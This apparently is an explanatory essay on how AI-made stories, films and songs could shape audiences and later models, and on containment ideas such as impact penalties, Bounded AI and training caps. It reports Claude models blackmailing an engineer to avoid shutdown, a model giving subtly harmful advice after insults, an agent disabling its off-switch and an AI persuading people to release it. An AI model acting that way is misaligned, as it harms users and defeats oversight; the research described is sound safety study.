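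AI models wrote all these documents, which included news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots. Fiction alone worked much less well. Tice and colleagues tried 5,219 rewritten public-domain stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. They suggest that too much of the text in such stories is plot and scenery, or that minor acts of kindness in fiction don't teach a small model what to do in a crisis.

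Anthropic had more success with stories. In a test scenario, some of its Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspected that the models had learned from science fiction how an AI behaves under threat. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced such behavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Later stories also described the characters' reasoning and feelings. Adding about 12,000 of these to other training documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and the researchers don't know which features of the stories made the difference.

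Other tests suggest that such effects may not last or spread far. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice's documents. The good and bad documents had the expected effects on answers to Tice's own questions. But after reasoning training, the documents made no consistent difference in realistic conversations or tasks, and on some tests the model trained on bad documents behaved better.

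Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed how easily later training can override what a model has read. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter, then on 8,192 examples of choosing ships for trading runs, in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit cut this to 13 percent. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

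AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that stories are unlikely to influence real systems much, partly because simple further training removed the bad tendency in one such experiment. Tice's results are more mixed. After identical further training, a model pretrained on ordinary data chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time. The rate was 43 percent for a model trained on the bad documents at the very end of pretraining, but 21 percent for one trained on them throughout.

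### Stories about people

An AI novelist will mostly write about people, and human characters can also influence a model trained on the stories. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the asker insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of ordinary conversations in which the user insulted it, but never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice after 0.9 percent of insults.

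A different company's model, Kimi-K2, wrote the stories, so the effect doesn't depend on a shared starting model. Each training example was a request for a story followed by the story, so it was clear that the text was fiction. This gives less reason to expect that a model will keep its characters' behavior separate from its own.

Models copied some characters more than others. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the model showed the helpful characters' habit in about half of its test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about a tenth. This suggests that an obvious villain in an AI's novel may be less of a problem than a kind doctor who quietly takes revenge on rude patients. But the experiment's stories had little plot and averaged at most about 1,000 words, so a full-length novel might have a different effect.

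The table converts the amounts of text in these experiments into novels, assuming 100,000 words per novel and four tokens for every three words.

| Experiment | Text, in novels | When the model read it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Story Imprinting*, sabotage stories | At most 1 | Fine-tuning | Harmful advice after 16 percent of insults |
| Kutasov and colleagues, first set of stories | About 100 | After pretraining | Less misbehavior |
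| OpenAI, good or bad documents | About 2,600 | Before reasoning training | No consistent difference in realistic tests |
| Tice and colleagues, documents added at the end | About 3,800 | Last billion tokens of pretraining | Misaligned choices: 74 percent with bad documents, 1 percent with good |
| Tice and colleagues, documents added throughout | About 41,000 | All of pretraining | 51 percent with bad documents, 9 percent with good |

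Timing and concentration seem to matter more than quantity. Tice's documents had a larger immediate effect when they made up half of the last billion tokens than when eleven times as many were spread throughout training. An AI's novels would usually be spread even more thinly, among billions of other documents. They would matter much more if a developer picked them for fine-tuning, perhaps because they were popular or well written.

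A songwriting AI scored on listening time gains nothing from how a model trained next year behaves, so any influence its songs had on that model would be unintended. An AI that did want to shape its successors might need only a novel's worth of stories, but a developer would still have to choose those stories for fine-tuning. People are already considering using fiction to shape AIs for good ends. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* mentions a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house" that would supply stories about cooperative AIs.

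### What happens when models learn from copies

*Model collapse* is the decline in quality that can occur when each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term and published a well-known paper on it in 2024. The decline can occur without any intent and regardless of what the works say.

Suppose a model learns the average tempo of *n* human songs and then writes *n* songs around that average. If tempo has variance σ² across songs, the expected squared error in the model's average is σ²/*n*. If each later model trains only on the songs of the one before it, every generation adds another σ²/*n*, so the expected squared error after *G* generations is *G*σ²/*n*.

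If developers keep all the earlier songs instead, each new batch is a smaller part of the collection and moves the average less. After *G* generations the expected error is

(σ²/*n*)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*G*²).

The sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After a hundred generations, the error is 100 times the original if developers replace the songs but only 1.63 times if they keep them, even though human songs then make up just 1 percent of the collection. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) examines how widely this result applies and notes that developers don't need to know which data are human.

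Replacing the data also loses rare styles. If one song in a thousand is a sea shanty, a random batch of 1,000 songs has a 37 percent chance of containing none. A model trained only on a batch without shanties can't learn them, and neither can its successors.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes that keeping the human data prevents collapse rather than just delaying it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that models trained on mixed data generally still collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. The papers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. *Strong Model Collapse* compares mixed data with the same amount of purely human data, while *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* examines whether models keep getting worse. In the tempo example, the mixed collection stays less accurate than an all-human one of the same size, but its error stops growing.

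*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) also stresses the difference between replacing data and accumulating it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), which covers models that make text, images and video, adds that models need a high enough proportion of real data to remain stable. A music developer who trained only on Deezer's newest uploads, many of which are now AI-made, would be much closer to replacing data than one who used the whole catalog.

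Model collapse could make later music worse, but it would hardly help anyone build a dangerous successor. Developers also have a commercial reason to prevent collapse, because their customers would notice bad songs, though they might miss a flaw that appears only in certain situations, such as a model giving bad advice only after a user insults it.

### Keeping AI works out of training data

Developers can filter training data by subject, but this misses much of the problem. A filter that removes discussion of AI could discard a human novel about a robot uprising and keep a romance written by an AI. The word lists that Tice and colleagues used for this purpose flagged 9.3 percent of their pretraining data. Removing that data lowered misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent, but adding documents about well-behaved AIs helped more.

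Inspecting each work more closely may not be enough either. In another experiment from *Story Imprinting*, characters showed through body language whether they liked working on spreadsheets, and two AI judges removed any story that stated the preference outright. The model still chose spreadsheet tasks 66 percent of the time after training on stories whose characters liked them, and 16 percent after training on stories whose characters didn't. In subliminal learning, an inspector would find nothing about the trait in the training data.

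Labels that identify the model behind each work would be more useful. A developer could then exclude works by any model that shares its own model's starting point, regardless of the works' content. An AI with an output limit already sends every work through a checkpoint, where the AI's owner could record the work. But the label may be lost when someone edits a song or copies a passage into a novel, and some musicians don't disclose that they use AI.

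Without labels, developers have to rely on detectors, which also flag some human works by mistake. Deezer's count of AI tracks includes only the ones its detector catches, so it doesn't measure how many the detector misses.

Even a good detector could leave enough AI work to affect later models. Suppose half of a collection is AI-made, and a detector removes 95 percent of the AI works and 1 percent of the human ones. AI works would still make up 4.8 percent of what remains, while sabotage stories made up 1.7 percent of the set that changed GPT-4.1. This comparison is a worst case because it assumes that the remaining AI works all share the same harmful trait and that the developer uses them for fine-tuning.

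Developers can also examine the new model itself. Amjith and colleagues compared student models' weights before and after fine-tuning and identified the hidden trait in nearly every model, including traits that never appeared in pictures. These traits were simple, such as cats or purple, and a tendency to take revenge on rude users may be harder to find.

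## Can the indirect effects be limited?

The indirect effects can be partly limited. A developer can remove much of an AI's incentive to steer its audience, but a film still changes people who watch and enjoy it. The surest way to reduce that effect is to show the film to fewer people. Profits and chips are easier to limit than beliefs because owners and governments can count them.

### A matrix for an AI film studio

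In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz describes a kind of AI that could have large effects in one chosen domain and only small ones elsewhere. He asks how large a system's effects can get and whether people could interrupt them in time, and he asks both questions about effects inside the domain and outside it. A system counts as Bounded AI if the four answers show that using it won't cause unacceptable damage. For an imaginary studio whose AI makes films, the answers might look like this.

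| | How large can the effects get? | Can people interrupt them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain: the films and their reception | As large as the studio's budget allows, and a flop only wastes money | Yes, the studio can cancel or withdraw a film |
| Outside the domain: beliefs, markets, later AI systems | No obvious limit, since one Chinese AI series has passed 4 billion views | Only partly, since viewers remember a film after the studio withdraws it |

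Mateusz wants the limits to be stronger outside the domain, where people have less control, and thinks it should be effectively impossible for effects to spread there. The film studio wrongly has stronger limits inside the domain than outside it.

Interrupting an effect also requires noticing it before it does too much harm. A studio could show each film to several thousand people before its release and survey them. But such a trial would miss an effect that takes years, like the one Brazilian soap operas apparently had on birth rates, or one that begins only when the film is widely discussed.

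Mateusz's own examples suggest that film is a poor fit. One is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells. He would not allow it to be good at modeling human psychology or social dynamics, because those abilities would help it persuade people to let it out of its domain. A screenwriting AI needs both. He calls a domain high-risk if the abilities that make an AI useful there are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. He counts psychotherapy as one such domain, and fiction seems to be another.

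He also describes a half-serious proposal called Sumerian Containment, in which developers would train a scientist AI only on texts in Sumerian, and a weaker AI would translate its answers into English if they were about medical research. A studio could borrow part of this idea by having its AI write only plot outlines, which human writers would turn into scripts. The AI would then have less control over the details that move an audience, but the films would lose much of their cost advantage.

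### Impact penalties

Instead of trying to keep effects inside the domain, a developer could make the AI itself try to avoid them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the AI's objective as

U = u − μR,

where u is the value of doing the task, R is the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They measure impact against a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on.

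Suppose a studio's AI can release a hit (value 100, impact 50), a dull film (value 20, impact 5), or nothing. These numbers are invented. The table shows how each choice would score.

| μ | Hit | Dull film | No release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 15 | 0 | Hit |
| 1.7 | 15 | 11.5 | 0 | Hit |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Dull film |
| 3 | −50 | 5 | 0 | Dull film |
| 5 | −150 | −5 | 0 | No release |

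The AI releases the hit when μ is below about 1.8 and the dull film when μ is between about 1.8 and 4. Above 4, it releases nothing. No setting of μ gives the studio the hit without its impact.

A cautious developer might start with a very high μ and lower it until the AI does something useful. In this example, the AI would release nothing, then the dull film, and then, when μ reached about 1.8, its impact would rise tenfold. Armstrong and Levinstein warn of this kind of jump. A developer could lower μ a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next step could skip the safe range and produce something dangerous. There may not even be a safe range, because the mere news that the AI had acted could influence economic policy or the development of other AI systems. This would be a particular problem for a film studio, which wants its releases to make news.

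Penalties work better when an AI can reach the same goal in a less disruptive way. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts a robot that can walk around a vase with one that has to make an omelette. The first can avoid breaking the vase by taking a few extra steps, but the second can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A suitable penalty would lead the first robot to go around the vase and still let the second break the eggs.

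A film can cause both kinds of damage. If the AI could cut a dangerous stunt from its hit and lower the impact from 50 to 30 without losing any value, it would prefer the safer version at any μ above zero. It would also prefer that version to the dull film until μ reached 3.2. But much of a hit's impact comes from many people watching it and caring about it, and the studio can't remove that impact without losing the hit.

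A penalty on each film's impact also doesn't limit the total impact. At μ = 3, every dull film adds 5 points to the AI's score, so the AI should keep releasing them for as long as people watch. If their effects simply add up, ten dull films would have as much impact as the hit. Armstrong and Levinstein see a similar danger in using many low-impact AIs, whose separate decisions could add up to a large effect. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and outputs, though they call this a patch rather than a general solution.

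### How would anyone measure impact?

The film example assumes someone can quantify R. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI would estimate how likely each combination of facts is with and without it, and the largest difference would be its impact. They hope that no AI could take over the world without disturbing many of these facts.

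Researchers who propose penalizing an AI for its impact on the world don't want to penalize effects that nobody could have predicted. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he got apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by one vote. The AI changed the result, but almost anything else that morning might have changed it too. The penalty would apply to a film that predictably moves a million votes, even if the AI chose the film only for its jokes. Impact penalties can thus reduce effects the AI doesn't intend, as well as those it does, provided it can predict them.

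Krakovna and colleagues use a more specific penalty, *relative reachability*, which is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world, compared with a baseline. In the version that ignores how long a return takes, a fashion that can change back adds no penalty, while the permanent loss of a language would add a large one. This would suit a developer who worries most about irreversible cultural change.

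*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looks at what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

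which is then divided by a scaling factor, multiplied by a weight λ and subtracted from the reward. The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses, since otherwise an agent could avoid being shut down without any penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without doing damage, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck for good. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent damage that the designers had not described. When λ was above 1, however, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching it ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goals, so the penalty outweighed the reward, just as too high a penalty would keep a studio from ever releasing a film.

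For an AI film-maker, a developer could choose auxiliary goals such as earning money, renting servers and gaining followers. The penalty would rise whenever a film made the AI better able to do these things. This fits a restriction meant to deny the AI resources, but it is less suited to one meant to prevent mass persuasion, because a series could change millions of opinions without giving the AI any more power.

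### Choosing what to compare with

Every penalty on side effects needs a baseline to measure change against, and a bad choice can lead to strange behavior. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent penalized for any difference from the starting state may take the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once someone eats it. A filmmaking AI with the same penalty might try to stop teenagers from inventing new slang, since that would also be a change from the starting state.

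Comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted causes a different problem. Suppose a vase on another belt is about to fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as impact. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to cancel that impact. Similarly, a film AI might release a hit, collect the revenue, and then release a bad sequel to make people forget the original.

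Both papers solve this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that the agent is penalized for an effect only once. The agent then has to forecast delayed effects, because a vase it puts on the belt does not break immediately. The simplest version of Turner's agent disabled its own off-switch because its penalty did not count an effect that came slightly later. Other versions looked nine steps ahead in tasks that lasted at most twenty, whereas a film AI would have to predict years of cultural change.

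A studio could also exempt the film from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss this kind of exemption for an AI that sends a single message. The penalty would discourage the AI from influencing the world in any other way, such as by breaking into a bank, but the message could still be very dangerous. For a film AI, this approach would limit its output to the film but would not limit the film's effects on its audience.

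Another of their ideas fits film better. Suppose an AI gives stock market advice, and a year later its owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty could compare the world where the AI's advice worked with one where equally successful advice came from a person or a lucky random choice. A studio could use the same kind of comparison when announcing that its film had sold ten million tickets. If a human-made film with those sales would have had an impact of 45, only 5 of the AI film's 50 units of impact would count, and releasing it would score higher than releasing nothing until μ reached 20.

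This matches the part of the working test about whether an AI's works do more harm than human-made ones would. But the other 45 units of impact would still happen, and they might include profits the restriction was supposed to deny the AI or its successors. The method also requires that a human film have a reasonable chance of the same success, so it is little help in judging a hit bigger than any that people have made.

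### Removing the reason to steer an audience

*Path-specific objectives* give the AI no credit for certain effects instead of penalizing it for them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the world *delicate* if designers find it hard to specify a good goal for them and an AI that tried to influence them could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be one example.

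The method begins with a diagram of what causes what. An arrow might run from a song to a listener's tastes, and another from her tastes to the AI's reward. During training, the developer simulates how her tastes would have developed under some default action, such as playing a random song, and calculates the reward using those simulated tastes. The AI's songs can still change her real tastes, but changing them no longer increases its reward.

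Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path, because it can respond to the person's position but has no reason to change it.

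In the earlier example with two styles of music, most listeners preferred A, but a system that looked far enough ahead played only B to create new B fans. If the developer calculates the score with listeners' current tastes, A scores higher over any number of rounds, so the system has no reason to convert people. But playing A for eleven rounds still raises its share of fans from 60 to about 87 percent, even though the system isn't trying to change anyone's taste.

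Farquhar and colleagues found the same limitation when they tested their method on the toy news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. The method slowed the change in readers' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15 percent to the training time. But interests still changed. They changed somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random, because readers in the simulation always became more interested in whatever they saw.

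The method therefore makes an AI safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that it rarely comes to harm unless someone is trying to influence it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But they also note that the content a user finds most interesting might happen to be the content that would radicalize them. The experiments on human-made stories add to this concern, because entertainment changed people's views about as much as stories designed to teach or persuade.

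The developer of an AI artist would also have to decide which parts of the audience are delicate. If all of a viewer's emotions counted as delicate, the AI would get no credit for a scene that made her cry. If only her political beliefs did, the AI could still gain by making her dependent on its next episode. A reasonable compromise might reward her enjoyment of the film tonight and treat her long-term tastes, habits and beliefs as delicate. The developer would then need to predict how her tastes, habits and beliefs would have changed without the film. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't settle this for effects over more than one step, so the developer would have to rely on assumptions or a simulation.

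A short training horizon is a simpler way to remove an AI's reason for converting listeners, as long as selection among competing versions doesn't restore a longer horizon. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent that by moving learners between copies of the environment. When Farquhar and colleagues used the same method on the news service, readers' interests changed less at first but more in the end, because moving the learners eventually made the recommendations more accurate. Like path-specific objectives, a short horizon leaves in place all the effects the AI isn't aiming for.

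### Limits outside the AI

Governments, streaming services and owners could instead limit what happens around the AI. The table matches some possible limits to the effects they would reduce. The last row draws on a published proposal, and the other matches are reasoned guesses about creative AI, not experimental results.

| Limit | Effect it would reduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the number of works | Crowding out of human artists | One hit can still reach everyone |
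| Cap on the AI's share of the audience | Shifts in belief and taste, and sameness | Services need honest counts of who watches |
| Disclosure that an AI made the work | Accidental training of later models on it | Labels may not make a work less persuasive |
| Many independent producers | Many works that push in the same direction | They may all use the same underlying model |
| Keeping owners from spending the proceeds on AI | Profits that pay for a stronger successor | Owners can spend other money instead |
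| Chip tracking and training caps | Training of a stronger successor, whoever pays for it | They don't change what the works do to people |

A cap on the number of works would help inspectors keep up but would do little to limit influence, since most works have few viewers. A cap on audience share addresses influence more directly. In the earlier example, a woman watched one film a month from an AI that always pushed her opinion in the same direction, and her opinion eventually moved 0.6 standard deviations. If a cap meant that only a quarter of her films came from that AI, and the rest had no effect on her opinion, it would move by about 0.15 on average. The studio could still make a hit, but only part of the public could watch it.

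Having many producers would make it less likely that all the films a viewer watches influence her in the same direction, and it would weaken each producer's incentive to change tastes. But competition could favor whichever producer makes the most habit-forming series, and a hundred studios that license one model could share its biases. Regulators would have to check where the models came from as well as who owned the studios.

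Separating owners from the profits is the most direct answer to the problem in Tegmark's story, where film profits pay for better hardware. The law could require a studio to put its profits into a fund that may not buy AI chips or invest in AI companies. An owner with other businesses could get around this by using the fund for their other expenses and spending the money saved on chips. Taking away the profits entirely would prevent this, but it would tempt the owner to lift the restriction on the AI.

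### Chip tracking and training caps

The most detailed external limits come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict AI training everywhere. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on a computer.

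The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the training code used only permitted techniques. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Owners would have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly two years.

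These rules would reduce the danger from film profits and from chip factories that grow to serve studios. A studio could buy a large cluster, but neither the studio nor anyone who took over the cluster could secretly train a stronger general model on it. The rules would not keep existing AI narrow, so a studio could still write its scripts with a general model from before the agreement. They also would not limit the scripts' effects on viewers.

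Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the coalition's technical body considers safe. Either the United States or China could veto an exception. They don't list film, but a studio could apply. If it got permission to train above 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to check that the result was really a film model, and video models have already shown abilities that nobody trained them for. A safer exception would let studios run existing models on as many monitored chips as they liked, but not train larger models.

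Better algorithms would gradually weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, the same training would take one twenty-seventh as many chips, so inspectors would have to monitor machines less powerful than a single H100 to maintain the same level of control. The rules might then cover many home computers. For this reason, the agreement would also restrict research on more efficient AI, a restriction that Scher and colleagues acknowledge is controversial. When they published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still saw no political will to adopt it.

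### The pressure to widen the domain

A restriction that works at first may not last. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky proposed a version of Tool AI that would calculate and display its best options and leave people to act on them, much as Google Maps suggests a route. A film AI of this kind would show producers its ten best scripts and let them choose.

The writer Gwern objected that such tools tend to become agents. According to *Satisf-AI*, an online essay written by May 2022, he argued that businesses profit by removing people from the process and letting the AI act on its own. A studio competing with thousands of new series a day would soon feel this pressure. Its producers would take time to choose among ten scripts, while a rival's AI could release all ten, see which one people watched and write the next episode overnight.

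Mateusz adds that people can stretch the definition of a tool while keeping to the letter of the rule. A studio could call its AI's advertising campaigns part of film-making, then its contract negotiations, and then the software it writes to render scenes. Each step would be easy to defend, but after a few the AI would be running a company. The AI might also have a reason to become more independent, since agency helps with most goals.

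Mateusz thinks his Bounded AI reduces the problem, though he doesn't claim it solves it. Because a Bounded AI may act on its own within its domain, an owner who already has an autonomous film-maker gains less by breaking the rules. He also points to Max Tegmark's more recent strategy of developing tool AI at full speed and allowing every tool that meets national safety standards. Companies that can make money within the rules would then have less reason to break them, and a competitor that ignored the standards would be breaking the law.

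*Satisf-AI* argues that the benefits of greater complexity often don't justify the resources it requires. For example, it may not be worth using vastly more computation to recommend slightly better movies. This argument is less convincing for making films, because when a few hits earn most of the money, even a small improvement in the chance of making one can be valuable. A studio may also be tempted to enter other markets, as Runway did with robotics. Commercial pressure therefore looks like a serious threat to any voluntary restriction, and an enforced one would need a written list of permitted tasks that the studio couldn't extend by itself.

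### Would a safe film AI be useful enough?

Yudkowsky objects that an AI weak enough to be safe may achieve too little, mainly because it can't stop other developers. If one company restricts its AI to films, another can still build something dangerous. Some researchers therefore want a limited AI to perform a *pivotal act*, a single intervention large enough to keep anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. A commenter on Mateusz's essay made this case, saying he doubted that people would stop at a safe level merely because limited AI was already valuable, and expected that many groups would soon be able to build powerful, unsafe systems.

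Mateusz replied that what people consider worth the risk depends partly on which AI systems they already have. If limited systems deliver much of what people want, fewer companies may think it worth building dangerous ones. *Satisf-AI* makes a similar argument, dividing the benefits people expect from AI into inventions, completed tasks and better decisions. It suggests that simpler tools could supply much of the first two, but says that decisions are harder. One of its readers thought that only a few jobs, such as curing aging, needed superintelligence.

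These replies work much better for medicine or engineering than for art. An AI that discovers drugs would satisfy some of the demand for a more general system, but an AI that makes films would not, because films can't replace things like cancer treatments. People also have more films, songs and novels than they could finish in a lifetime. Restricting one company's AI to creative work would therefore do little to slow other companies.

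Creative AI could be more useful alongside a ban enforced by other measures. Scher and colleagues want to preserve safe uses of AI during a halt that might last decades, and entertainment could give the public and the industry something to lose if the agreement collapsed. Existing models running on monitored chips might be good enough for that purpose, since the films wouldn't have to come from a superhuman artist.
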